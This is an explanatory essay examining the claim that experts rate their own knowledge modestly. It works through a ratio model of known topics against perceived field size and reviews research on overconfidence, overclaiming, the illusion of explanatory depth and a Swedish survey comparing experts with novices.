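# Why experts may rate their own knowledge modestly, and how to judge claims of expertise

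## What the argument says and the terms it uses

People who have studied a subject for decades often say they know little about it, while some beginners talk as though they know nearly all of it. A common explanation is that people discover how large a field is as they learn it. Someone who has read one textbook may think it covers most of the subject, whereas a researcher has seen the specialist journals and the unsolved problems. If that explanation is right, modesty is a sign of expertise, and an interviewer should be warier of a candidate who rates their own knowledge nine out of ten than of one who rates it six.

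The explanation concerns self-ratings, which are people's own judgements of how much they know or how good they are, given as a number, a rank or a label such as "advanced". An accurate self-rating requires metaknowledge, which is knowledge of what one does and does not know.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Learning enlarges what a person knows about a field.
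2. Learning enlarges the person's picture of the field by an even larger factor.
3. People rate their knowledge by the share of the field that they think they know.
4. So experts rate their own knowledge lower than beginners do.
5. So a modest self-rating is evidence of expertise, and a confident one is evidence of ignorance.

Step 2 is about perceived field size, meaning how much a person believes there is to know, which may be far less than there is. This has to grow "by an even larger factor" than the person's knowledge, because discovering new questions isn't enough to lower a self-rating. Suppose a student thinks a subject has 50 topics and knows 10 of them. A year later she knows 30 topics and thinks there are 100. She is now aware of 70 topics she doesn't know, up from 40, but her self-rating goes up because the share she thinks she knows has risen from 20% to 30%.

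Step 3 is a claim about how people rate their own knowledge, and it could easily be false. A person might base her rating on an exam mark, a job title or a comparison with a colleague, rather than on her picture of the field. That picture could then grow without changing her rating.

Step 4 also doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3, because those steps describe how one person changes over time, while step 4 compares two groups of people. People who stay in a field long enough to become experts may have been more confident from the start than those who left. If so, experts could rate their own knowledge higher than beginners do, even if every expert had grown humbler.

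Step 5 reverses the reasoning, from "experts tend to be modest" to "modest people tend to be experts". The reversal works only if experts give low ratings more often than beginners do, but many people rate their knowledge low because they know little.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing two versions of step 4. In the weak version, experts rate themselves lower than an onlooker would expect. In the strong version, they rate themselves lower than novices rate themselves. Suppose a physics professor rates her knowledge of physics six out of ten, when her neighbour expected nine, and one of her first-year students gives their own knowledge a three. The weak version is true of this professor but the strong version is false, and a stranger who knew only the two self-ratings should trust the person with the higher one. Step 5 therefore depends on the strong version, which failed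 when tested in a survey of Swedish academics and students. Most people have probably noticed the weak version, because a famous scientist who professes ignorance is more memorable than a student who does.

### Where the idea comes from

People usually trace the argument to Socrates. In Plato's *Apology* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates tells the court at his trial in Athens that his friend Chaerephon once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates. The priestess replied that no one was. Socrates did not think he was wise, so he set out to refute the oracle by finding a wiser man. He questioned a politician with a reputation for wisdom and concluded that neither of them knew "anything fine and good", but that the politician thought he did. He then questioned poets, who could not explain their own poems.

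The craftsmen are the most relevant case because they were experts. Socrates found that they knew their crafts, and many things he didn't, but wrongly supposed that their skill made them wise about weightier matters too. So the experts in the story are right about their own field and overconfident outside it, while Socrates, the modest man, has by his own account almost no knowledge to be modest about. He takes the oracle to mean, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, *The Apology of Socrates*, that the wisest man knows his wisdom "is in truth worth nothing". This praises him for reporting his ignorance accurately, which a beginner can do as well as anyone.

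The other favourite quotation comes from Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874): "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge". Darwin was answering people who asserted that science could never discover the origin of humankind, and he observed that those who know little are the ones who declare a problem insoluble. Their confidence was in a single claim about the limits of science, and they may have had no particular view of how much biology they knew. Darwin himself is a better example of a modest expert. A few lines later, he writes that the naturalist Ernst Haeckel's knowledge was on many points "much fuller than mine". But he is comparing himself with another expert there, so the remark doesn't show how he would have compared himself with a beginner.

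Sociologists and philosophers of science came closest to step 2. Wehling (2021), in *Why Science Does Not Know*, traces how these scholars came to treat ignorance as something that research produces as well as removes. In the mid-1980s the philosopher Jerome Ravetz wrote that "relevant ignorance" was growing even faster than knowledge. In 1987 the sociologist Robert Merton made the milder claim that each contribution to knowledge makes people aware of something else they do not know, so manifest ignorance grows along with manifest knowledge. The environmental sociologist Matthias Groß similarly writes in *Don’t mind the knowledge gap* that in virtually every research project new knowledge reveals gaps that no one could have recognised before.

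Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, counts the sociologist Wolfgang Krohn among those who say that ignorance grows whenever knowledge expands, and he thinks the claim as stated is wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anna Leuschner. Nobody knows exactly how much cloud formation contributes to the world's climate. Stone Age people were just as ignorant of this, and climate research only made people aware of the gap. Wilholt therefore distinguishes total ignorance, which grows only when people lose knowledge, from conscious ignorance, which is what people are aware of not knowing. Conscious ignorance, which others call known unknowns, tends to grow as science advances.

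For Wilholt, to have a known unknown, a person must understand a question that has a correct answer, lack a correct answer to it, and believe both that an answer exists and that she doesn't have it. These conditions are quite demanding, and the psychologist David Dunning made the same point when he told the journalist Corey Powell, in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*, that "to know that you don't know something, you need to know something".

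It takes knowledge to see a gap, so experts should be able to list more of the gaps in their field than beginners can. That does not by itself mean they will rate their own knowledge lower. In Merton's version, ignorance and knowledge grow together, which leaves open whether the share a person thinks she knows goes up or down. Ravetz does say that ignorance grows faster, but he had in mind unforeseen effects of technology, and people cannot be modest because of gaps that nobody has noticed. For example, industry produced chlorofluorocarbons in bulk from the 1930s, before anyone considered that they might rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Wehling denies that knowledge and ignorance must increase together automatically. All of these writers are discussing the sciences as collective enterprises, and none of them set out to explain how an individual chemist would rate her own knowledge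 of chemistry.

### Four kinds of self-report

There are at least four different things a person might report about her own knowledge, and people often treat them as one.

She might estimate the share of the field that she knows: "I know perhaps a tenth of what there is to know about Roman history." Steps 2 and 3 are about only this one of the four, since it depends directly on how large she thinks the field is.

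She might give her rank among peers, as students do when they guess which quarter of the class their test score fell in. Participants in the Dunning-Kruger studies estimated ranks of this kind, and low scorers greatly overestimated theirs. A rank depends on what she believes about other people. If the amount there is to know in the field doubled for everyone, her rank would stay the same.

Or she might state her confidence in one answer. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants said whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely it was, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly. Across such questions, their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

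Finally, she might claim to know a particular thing. Wilholt gives the example of Christopher Columbus, who thought he knew roughly how far Japan lay from the Canary Islands. The true distance is almost five times what he believed. Claims like this can be false without the speaker lying, and a single well-chosen question can show that they are false.

The same person can consistently score high on some of these and low on others. A beetle specialist might say that she knows 2% of what there is to know about beetles, that she is among the ten best beetle taxonomists in Europe, that she is 99% sure which species is in the jar, and that she has no idea what its larvae eat. Her first statement is modest, and the other three are simply informative. A listener would be wrong to treat the 2% as a rank, or to conclude from her certainty about the jar that she overrates her knowledge in general.

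The four also differ in how far anyone can check them. An examiner can test a class and compare students' guessed ranks with their real ones, or ask a hundred questions and count how often answers marked "90% sure" were right. Nobody can measure everything there is to know about beetles, so there is no correct figure to compare with the specialist's 2%. Researchers can therefore test whether experts give lower shares than beginners, but not which group is nearer the truth.

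### Who counts as an expert

Comparisons between experts and beginners also depend on how the researcher picks the experts. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* collects general definitions that differ. A dictionary defines an expert as someone "very skillful and well-informed in some special field", and an encyclopedia entry adds long experience and recognition by the public or by peers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add superior performance that the person can reproduce, but note that not everyone who studies expertise requires it. Some researchers rely on nominations by colleagues, who may judge by credentials.

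Credentials, years of service and measured performance tend to identify the same people in some lines of work and different people in others. Larrick and Feiler argue that experience builds expertise only where people get immediate and accurate feedback, and that feedback can be accurate only if the task itself is predictable. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast of rain was right. Someone who advises governments on the politics of the next thirty years may retire before learning whether her predictions were right, so she could be very experienced and still predict no better than when she started.

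This affects the argument's first step, which assumes that the expert knows more. That is a safe assumption for a physicist with a doctorate compared with a first-year student, but less safe for someone who is an expert by title or long service. Such a person's confidence is little evidence of how knowledge affects self-ratings. Selecting experts by reputation adds another problem. If colleagues judge one another partly by how sure they sound, a researcher who recruits the people with the best reputations will recruit confident people, and will then find that experts are confident.

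### Calibration and the three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often the person is right. Someone who says "90% sure" a hundred times and is right about ninety times is well calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from expertise. Someone who knows nothing about liqueurs or gemstones could answer many two-option questions about them by tossing a coin, report 50% confidence each time, and be almost perfectly calibrated. Someone who gets 95% of the same questions right but reports 80% confidence is worse calibrated, despite knowing far more.

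Moore and Healy separate three failings that researchers have called "overconfidence." Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. To measure it, researchers ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time.

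A person prone to one of these may not be prone to the others, and Moore and Healy show that the task matters a great deal. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but mistakenly think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which the average participant saw only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student on a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. Those participants were far too modest about their standing, since rivals drawn from the same pool should win about half the time. A person can therefore be both overconfident and underconfident about the same test, so calling someone "modest" is not very informative unless we specify what they are modest about.

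None of the three kinds applies to a person's estimate of how much of a field she knows, because each compares a belief with something a researcher can check, and nobody can check how much there is to know in a field such as physics. Overclaiming is a separate error, in which a person claims to know particular things that she does not know.

Skill and good feedback do not seem to eliminate overconfidence either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Patrick Heck and colleagues (2025), who found that tournament chess players stayed overconfident despite years of precise, public feedback on how well they played.

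Psychologists disagree about how much overconfidence depends on the person and how much on the situation. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence that a person's overconfidence is consistent across tasks, occasions and methods of measurement. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, concluded that the three kinds of overconfidence share a common core that is stable over short and long periods. If they are right, a self-rating depends partly on temperament, and two people who know the same amount can be expected to rate themselves differently.

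## How seeing more of a field can lower a self-rating

Two steps of the argument fit into one formula: that learning enlarges a person's picture of the field by a larger factor than it enlarges her knowledge, and that she rates herself by the share she thinks she knows. Let K be the number of topics she knows, F the perceived field size, counted in topics, and R her self-rating. Then

R = K / F

Her rating falls only when the field she is aware of grows by a larger factor than her knowledge does. If a year of study triples what she knows and quadruples the field she is aware of, her rating falls by a quarter, although she has learned a great deal.

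### A worked case

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the argument. The last column uses an assumed true total of 10,000 topics in the field.

| | Topics known (K) | Perceived field size (F) | Self-rating (K/F) | True share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 50 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Graduate | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 2% |
| Expert | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% | 30% |

From novice to graduate, K grows tenfold and F twentyfold, so the rating halves. From graduate to expert, K grows fifteenfold and F tenfold, so the rating rises to three-quarters of the novice's.

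The expert's 30% is exactly right, while the novice's rating is 200 times too high and the graduate's is ten times too high. A modest rating can therefore be accurate even when it is lower than a beginner's, and encouraging the expert to raise hers would make it wrong. The top scorers in the Dunning-Kruger studies differ from her because they underestimate their rank.

The least confident person in the table is the graduate, who is halfway along. The expert already sees the field at its full size, so each new topic she learns raises her rating. If the formula is right, people should become more modest for a while as they learn, and then less so. The expert's rating can still fall if the field itself grows. If other researchers add 2,000 topics while she learns 300, the share she knows drops from 30% to 27.5%, and she will rate herself lower if she is aware of the additions.

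A novice outrates an accurate expert only if she underestimates the size of the field by a larger factor than the expert's lead in knowledge. Here the expert knows 150 times as many topics, so the novice must believe that the field is less than one 150th of its real size. If she guesses that it has 70 topics instead of 50, her rating is 29%, just under the expert's, even though the real number is 10,000. The more two people differ in knowledge, the larger the beginner's mistake has to be, so a reversal is easiest between people who are fairly close, such as a student after one course and the same student after three.

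The formula also shows that the same experience can lower one person's rating and raise another's. Suppose a book introduces forty topics its reader had never heard of and teaches ten of them, adding 10 to K and 40 to F. The novice goes from 20 of 50 to 30 of 90, and her rating drops from 40% to 33%. Someone more cautious, who thought he knew 5 topics of 100, goes to 15 of 140, and his rating rises from 5% to 11%. The book lowers a reader's rating if the share of new topics it teaches, here a quarter, is below that rating. The higher a person's current rating, the more easily it can be lowered in this way.

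### What counts as a topic

The formula requires a fixed number of topics, but people can divide a field into pieces of any size. Suppose a man who has read a general history of France divides the subject into 20 topics, one of which is the Revolution, and thinks he knows 5 of them. He rates himself at 25%. A historian then shows him that each topic contains about a hundred smaller ones, such as the grain trade or the sale of church land, and he realises that he knows about 6 of the hundred in each of his 5 topics. He now knows 30 topics of 2,000, or 1.5%. He knows as much history as before, but his rating has fallen because he is using a finer list.

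There may be no most detailed list of a field's topics. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete because the world is infinitely complex. He says that completely understanding even one phenomenon would take Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows every variable and condition in a system. If he is right, no field has a true number of topics, and the 10,000 in the table is a convention. Everyone's share of all chemistry knowledge would then be close to zero, too small to distinguish a professor from a pupil.

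People do rate their knowledge well above zero, so they must be measuring it against something smaller than everything there is to know, perhaps a syllabus, a standard textbook, or what a competent colleague would know. A pupil who says he knows 60% of chemistry may mean school chemistry, while a professor who says 10% may mean everything in the journals, and both may be right. Their ratings don't conflict, and a listener can't compare them directly, because they refer to different bodies of knowledge.

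Heck asks whether scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding. His remedy is for them to expect any explanation to fail eventually and to try to make it fail, so that they stay aware it is provisional. He recommends formal modelling and preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data) to expose what a researcher only thought she understood. This suggests a source of modesty that the ratio leaves out. Two scientists could know equally much about a field but differ in how aware they are of its gaps, because one has had more practice at looking for them.

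### The circle and its edge

A popular image of knowledge as a circle, with the unknown outside it, seems to support the argument without any formula. As the circle grows, its edge gets longer, so people who know more are in contact with more of the unknown.

If a circle's area stands for what a person knows and its edge for her open questions, her knowledge grows faster than her questions as the circle expands. A circle of radius r has an area of πr² and an edge of length 2πr. When the radius grows from 1 to 10, the edge grows tenfold, from about 6 to about 63, while the area grows a hundredfold, from about 3 to about 314. She then has ten times as many open questions as before, but only a tenth as many for each thing she knows.

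Suppose a person's knowledge is a circle of radius r and she can see one unit beyond its edge, so the field she perceives is a circle of radius r + 1. If she rates herself by the share of that field she knows, her rating is r²/(r + 1)². As r grows from 1 to 10, her rating rises from 25% to 83%, even though the area she can see but doesn't know grows sevenfold.

Changing the shape doesn't make the image explain lower self-ratings. If knowledge is a ball, its surface grows a hundredfold when its radius grows tenfold, but its volume grows a thousandfold. A specialist's knowledge might be more like a tunnel, since she pushes forward in one direction. Drawn flat, the tunnel is a strip. A strip one unit wide has an edge of 4 and an area of 1 when it is one unit long, and an edge of 202 and an area of 100 when it is a hundred units long. If the edge stands for open questions and the area for things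 known, the open questions for each thing known fall from 4 to about 2 and then stay there. So in this picture, even for the narrowest specialist, learning more never lowers the share she thinks she knows.

The share of the visible field that people know falls only if the distance they can see beyond the circle's edge grows by a larger factor than its radius. Someone at radius 10 who could see 20 units beyond the edge, instead of one, would think she knew 11% of the field. This could well happen, since an experienced researcher has heard of whole specialities that she has never studied. But the circle gives no reason to expect it, so anyone who uses the image to explain expert modesty is assuming what needs to be proved. Merton's claim that ignorance and knowledge grow together fits the circle without this assumption, but the argument for expert modesty depends on it.

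Another way to save the image is to drop the assumption that people rate themselves by a share. A researcher who judged herself by the number of questions she couldn't answer would feel ten times as ignorant at radius 10 as at radius 1. Whether people attend to the number of their gaps, the proportion, or neither is a psychological question that geometry can't settle.

### Asking people what they are missing

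Experimenters can test part of this by drawing a person's attention to gaps in her knowledge without teaching her anything. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) did this in *Known Unknowns*, where they argued that people are overconfident partly because they neglect missing evidence. An older explanation for overconfidence was that people dwell on the evidence for the answer they already favour.

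One example is the American certainty before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction. Most American observers did not know why he was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. He might have wanted the world to think he had such weapons, or to think he had none. An observer who noticed that she didn't know his motive would have gained no new evidence about the weapons, but she would have had a reason to be less sure.

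In the first study, 134 students at the University of Colorado Boulder answered ten two-option questions, such as whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce held office first, and rated their chance of being right from 50% to 100%. For three of the questions, they also typed their reasons for feeling more or less confident, and later rated each reason on a seven-point scale from known to unknown. On these three questions, they were 67.4% confident on average and got 62.2% right. Each additional point towards "unknown" was associated with about three percentage points less confidence, but students who gave more unknown reasons did not get significantly fewer answers right.

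Two coders also judged how strongly each student's reasons favoured the chosen answer. Their judgements explained about 2% of the variation in confidence, and adding the ratings of known and unknown raised the figure to 15%. But the study is correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that students who already felt unsure may have had more unknowns to write about.

The other two studies were experiments. In the second, 254 people from a subject pool at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight general-knowledge questions with four options each, and could win a bonus for correct answers and accurate probability estimates. One group answered without a prompt. A second group was prompted to "consider the unknowns" by writing down "two pieces of missing information or two unknown factors" that would help them choose. For example, someone asked which of four cars has the largest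 engine might write that she doesn't know whether a Lancer is a sedan or an SUV. The third group received the established remedy for overconfidence, "consider the alternative", and wrote two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right.

In the third study, 250 people from an online panel (average age 49) answered ten two-option questions without a prompt, then ten more with one of the two prompts. The researchers drew the questions at random from a collection of 778,169 because the ones they had picked for the second study might have been unusually tricky.

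| Study and condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study: no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Second study: consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Second study: consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Third study: before "consider the alternative" | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
| Third study: with "consider the alternative" | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |
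| Third study: before "consider the unknowns" | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| Third study: with "consider the unknowns" | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |

The two prompts seem to work in different ways. In the second study, people who considered the alternative were no less confident than those without a prompt, but they got more answers right, probably because some of them abandoned a wrong choice. People who considered the unknowns became less confident in both studies, and the share they got right did not change significantly in either. "Consider the unknowns" lowered confidence more than "consider the alternative" did, but its advantage in reducing overconfidence was too small in both studies to rule out chance.

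A prompt that lowered everyone's confidence would make judgments worse on topics where people were already well calibrated. To check for this in the third study, Walters and colleagues used one group's unprompted answers to identify the topics on which people tended to be overconfident. They then measured the prompt's effect in the other group, so that a chance run of bad answers couldn't be mistaken for an improvement. On the four topics where people were overconfident, which included calorie counts and atomic weights, the prompt reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other five, such as state populations and car mileage, people were slightly underconfident, by 2.6 points without the prompt and 3.9 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

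That is encouraging, but the evidence that the prompt worked better in the first set of topics than in the second fell just short of the usual standard of p < 0.05 (p = 0.063). The comparison was also between topics, not people, so it doesn't show how the prompt affects someone who is generally well calibrated.

The experiments support part of the argument's third step, since noticing gaps lowered people's confidence in a single answer while their knowledge stayed the same. But a person might become less confident in one answer without changing her view of how much geography she knows. The experiments did not test the second step, because the researchers neither taught anyone a field nor asked how large anyone thought a field was. They also did not recruit experts. They drew two samples from universities and one from an online panel, and they asked trivia questions.

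### Gaps that a prompt can and cannot reach

Walters and colleagues expect the effect of asking people what they are missing to depend on expertise. They imagine an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she asks herself whether Iraq has enriched uranium and realises that she doesn't know, that is a known unknown. If she understands why uranium matters but doesn't think of it, they call the gap a retrievable unknown, and a prompt could bring it to mind. If she has never heard that such weapons need enriched uranium, the gap is an unretrievable unknown, and a prompt won't reveal it unless she first learns some physics.

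A novice's perceived field size stays small partly because she can't call to mind many of the things she doesn't know. The prediction for experts is more complicated because they can recall many of their unknowns but may not do so when they rate themselves. An expert may be able to name hundreds of gaps in her knowledge if asked, but otherwise she may have only a few in mind, so her F is much smaller than it would be if she spent an afternoon listing them. If so, the same biologist might rate herself lower on the way home from a specialist conference than after a day of teaching first-year students, even though her knowledge hasn't changed. The researchers did not test these predictions, as they never compared people with different amounts of expertise.

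Some earlier work that they cite points the other way. Fox and Clemen (2005) asked people for the probabilities of several possible outcomes, and the answers were closer to equal odds when people knew less about the events. With two outcomes, for example, people who knew little tended towards 50% for each. They were therefore already hedging without being prompted. A beginner may have a fair sense that he knows little even if he can't name anything he is missing.

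### Familiar and unfamiliar surroundings

People also take cues about their own knowledge from the part of a field in front of them. In seven studies reported in *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2025), people saw invented terms mixed with real ones and said which they knew. Researchers use invented terms to measure overclaiming because any claim to know one must be an error. People claimed more knowledge of the invented terms when the real terms were familiar than when they were obscure.

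The journal's newsletter, OBHDP (2025), gives an example from finance. People were more likely to claim to know two invented terms, "reversed index" and "rule of dividend yield", when the list also included "bond", "debt" and "annuity" than when it included "hurdle rate" (the lowest return at which a firm will invest) and "realized volatility" (how much a price actually moved over some past period). The researchers' explanation is that someone who recognises "bond", "debt" and "annuity" concludes that she knows about finance, and then that she must know "reversed index" too, since it sounds like finance.

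This resembles a rough version of the ratio. A person can't go through every term in finance, but she can judge her knowledge of the field by how many terms on a page she recognises. If she recognises nine out of ten, she will feel that she knows the subject, and if she recognises only two on another list, she will feel that she knows less. Her sense of her own knowledge therefore depends on which terms she sees as well as on how much she knows.

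If people work this way, learning could plausibly lower a self-rating. Beginners mostly see the best-known terms, because introductory books consist of them, while researchers read difficult papers full of terms from neighbouring specialities. A researcher would recognise far more of the field than a beginner, but perhaps a smaller share of the terms she encounters.

The experiments support the idea that surroundings affect how much people think they know. They don't test whether learning more has this effect, because the researchers changed the list of terms and not what anyone had learned. The results might differ between lists because obscure terms make people more careful, or because familiar ones make them reckless. Participants also reported only whether they knew particular terms, and someone could become more careful about that without lowering her estimate of how much of finance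 she knows. In an earlier paper, summarised in OBHDP (2024), the same three researchers proposed that people who know more about a topic are less likely to overclaim. That would make experts more accurate about particular terms, but not necessarily more modest about finance in general.

### A first course can have the opposite effect

Introductory courses can make students less careful about what they claim to know, which suggests that learning doesn't always enlarge the picture of a field faster than it enlarges knowledge. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025) describes research in which Atir and Dunning asked students to rate their familiarity with real and invented terms before and after a semester. Students who took introductory finance claimed 56% more knowledge of invented financial terms at the end than at the start, while students in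 a class on another subject claimed 8% more. In a second study, which covered psychology and law courses, the psychology students still overclaimed more two years later than they had before the course.

Students who choose finance may differ from other students, so the researchers also ran two online experiments. They gave some participants one short lesson on a topic such as GPS technology and others a lesson on a control topic. Afterward, the GPS group was significantly more likely to claim knowledge of invented GPS terms. Their confidence about real GPS terms that the lesson hadn't covered also matched their actual knowledge less well.

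Atir and Dunning offer two explanations. Students begin to see themselves as something like experts, so they assume they understand anything that sounds related. The course also gives them a framework that an unfamiliar term seems to fit, so they guess its meaning and mistake the guess for knowledge.

In terms of the ratio, K may have gone from 20 to 60 during the course while F went only from 50 to 100, which would raise the rating from 40% to 60%. This is a guess, since the researchers measured claims to know terms and not shares of a field, but it is a plausible one. An introductory course has a syllabus and an exam, and a student who has passed the exam may feel that he has covered the subject. If learning does lower self-ratings, it probably starts to do so after the first course, when students meet material that nobody has selected for them. Partly to make this happen sooner, the researchers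 advise teachers to discuss openly what the course leaves out, as well as to give low-stakes quizzes and have students explain things to one another.

### Explaining how a zip works

So far K has stood for what a person knows, but her rating depends on what she thinks she knows, and she can be wrong about that too. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

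*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale. Across several versions of the procedure, people rated their understanding lower after writing an explanation than before.

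The effect depends heavily on the kind of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Rozenblit and Keil found no such drop for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and a much smaller one for facts and for the plots of films. Gaps in factual knowledge are easy to notice. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Portugal finds out within a second, because she either comes up with a name or doesn't. But someone who wonders whether she understands a zip pictures a slider closing a row of teeth, which feels like understanding. She doesn't find out until she has to write the steps down that she can't explain why the teeth hold once the slider has passed, or how the same slider pulls them apart.

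Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to the argument's second step, though only on the scale of a single device. A person's rating may fall because she discovers that there was more to explain than she had supposed (F was too small) or that she knew less than she had supposed (K was too large), and the experiment can't separate the two. The argument for expert modesty relies on F, whereas a correction to K can make a person more modest without teaching her anything new about the extent of the subject.

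People can make K too large by counting knowledge that is not in their own heads. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from outside sources, such as a search engine or an AI system, and that this illusion will grow as such sources become easier to use. Having to write the explanation unaided would exclude that outside knowledge from K.

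Another explanation is that participants interpret the question differently the second time, rather than discovering their ignorance. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz discuss the possibility that people first rate how well they understand what a device does, and rate how well they understand its mechanism only after they have had to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes a similar point about ordinary English. Someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. If participants took the first question in that sense, both ratings may have been accurate, because they knew how to use a zip but couldn't explain its mechanism. The training on the scale, which included examples of deep understanding, should have reduced this confusion, but people can still fall back on the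 everyday meaning when they rate a device.

Rozenblit and Keil also relied on what people said about their own explanations, as the University of Liverpool psychologist Rebecca Lawson points out in *The science of cycology* (2006). She wanted to know how accurate the explanations were, and chose the bicycle because even people who don't cycle have seen thousands of them. She found that people made frequent and serious mistakes about its basic design, such as believing that the chain goes around the front wheel as well as the back one. Some still made mistakes when she showed them a real bicycle during the test.

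Lawson's study is also one of the few of its kind to include experts. The bicycle experts made fewer errors than other people, but they did make some. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in expert adults as well as in novices. This complicates the argument that seeing more of a field makes experts rate themselves modestly. If experts already knew how much there was to explain, trying to explain it should barely change their ratings. Experts whose ratings do fall had overrated themselves at first, and they lowered their ratings after trying to explain something, as a beginner would.

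## Whether experts rate their knowledge lower than novices do

*Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* (Hansson, Buratti and Allwood, 2017) directly tests the argument's fourth step, that experts rate themselves lower than beginners do. The researchers asked 380 experts and 401 students at Swedish universities how much of their field they knew. They had found the idea behind this step in Ravetz, Krohn and Groß, among others, and knew of no earlier attempt to test it.

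### The Swedish survey

The experts held doctorates in history, medicine, physics or psychology and had about twenty years of research experience on average. The novices were first-year undergraduates in the same subjects. For each of 36 subject areas, half of them from their own discipline, participants estimated what percentage of "everything there is to know" they knew. They also estimated what percentage is known today by at least one person.

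Hansson and colleagues ran the survey twice with different people, first asking participants how much they did not know and then how much they did know.

| Average estimate, as a share of everything there is to know | Experts, first survey | Novices, first survey | Experts, second survey | Novices, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What I know of my own discipline | 29.7% | 18.8% | 25.9% | 16.2% |
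| What anyone knows of my own discipline | 47.9% | 42.9% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| What I know of the other disciplines | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| What anyone knows of the other disciplines | 48.5% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 51.3% |

The second survey is easier to interpret. Experts claimed to know 25.9% of their discipline and novices 16.2%. The gap is far too large to put down to chance, and Hansson and colleagues had predicted that novices would claim more. The two groups gave much the same figures for other disciplines, which counts against the possibility that older people simply rate themselves higher. The experts were 51 on average and the novices 25, so a general effect of age should have appeared there too.

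In the first survey, the published table labels the figures for participants' own knowledge "own ignorance", but they must be the percentages participants thought they knew. If the label were right, the experts would have felt more ignorant than the novices, as the argument says they should, but the average first-year student would have been claiming to know 81% of everything there is to know in her own discipline and 90% of everything in the other three. Hansson and colleagues also write that experts rated their ignorance lower than novices did, and they treat the figures as percentages known in their discussion, although they don't say that they reversed the answers.

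The ends of the response scale read "No knowledge" and "All knowledge", so some people may have answered according to the labels and overlooked the "not" in the question. Hansson and colleagues acknowledge that the "not" may have confused some participants. The second survey avoids this problem and gives nearly the same result, so it deserves most of the weight.

The two groups' ratings overlapped considerably. If the ratings in the second survey followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert would have given a higher figure than a randomly chosen novice about two times in three. Discipline mattered more than expertise. Across both groups, psychologists claimed to know 29.2% of their subject and physicists only 13.1%. Comparing a psychologist's self-rating with a physicist's would therefore tell a listener more about the disciplines than about the two people.

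### Modesty about the subject and modesty about oneself

Experts were no more inclined than novices to think that much of their discipline remained undiscovered. The only significant difference was among physicists in the first survey, and it counted against the argument. Researchers thought that people already know 51.3% of what there is to know in physics, while students put the figure at 35.6%. This difference did not appear in the second survey.

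This is a weaker test of the argument's second step than it seems. A student who thinks history has 100 topics, 45 of which somebody knows, gives the same answer, 45%, as a professor who thinks it has 10,000 topics, 4,500 of which somebody knows.

One result slightly supported the argument. People tended to think that less was known in their own discipline than in the others, as though gaps were easier to see up close. But only the physicists showed this clearly, and historians leaned the other way. Hansson and colleagues suggest that learning might be like walking through thick jungle, where it is hard to see one's surroundings, rather than like climbing higher and seeing further, as the usual metaphor has it.

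Experts doubted the reach of science more than novices did. In the second survey, their average agreement with statements such as "Scientists can ultimately get to the truth" was 2.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.9 for novices. They still rated their own knowledge higher, and in both groups a person's view of scientific certainty was almost unrelated to how much she thought she knew. The researchers suspect that participants relied partly on their status, so that someone who thinks of herself as an expert concludes that she must know a lot. If they are right, the argument's third step, that people rate themselves by the share of the field they think they know, is at best incomplete.

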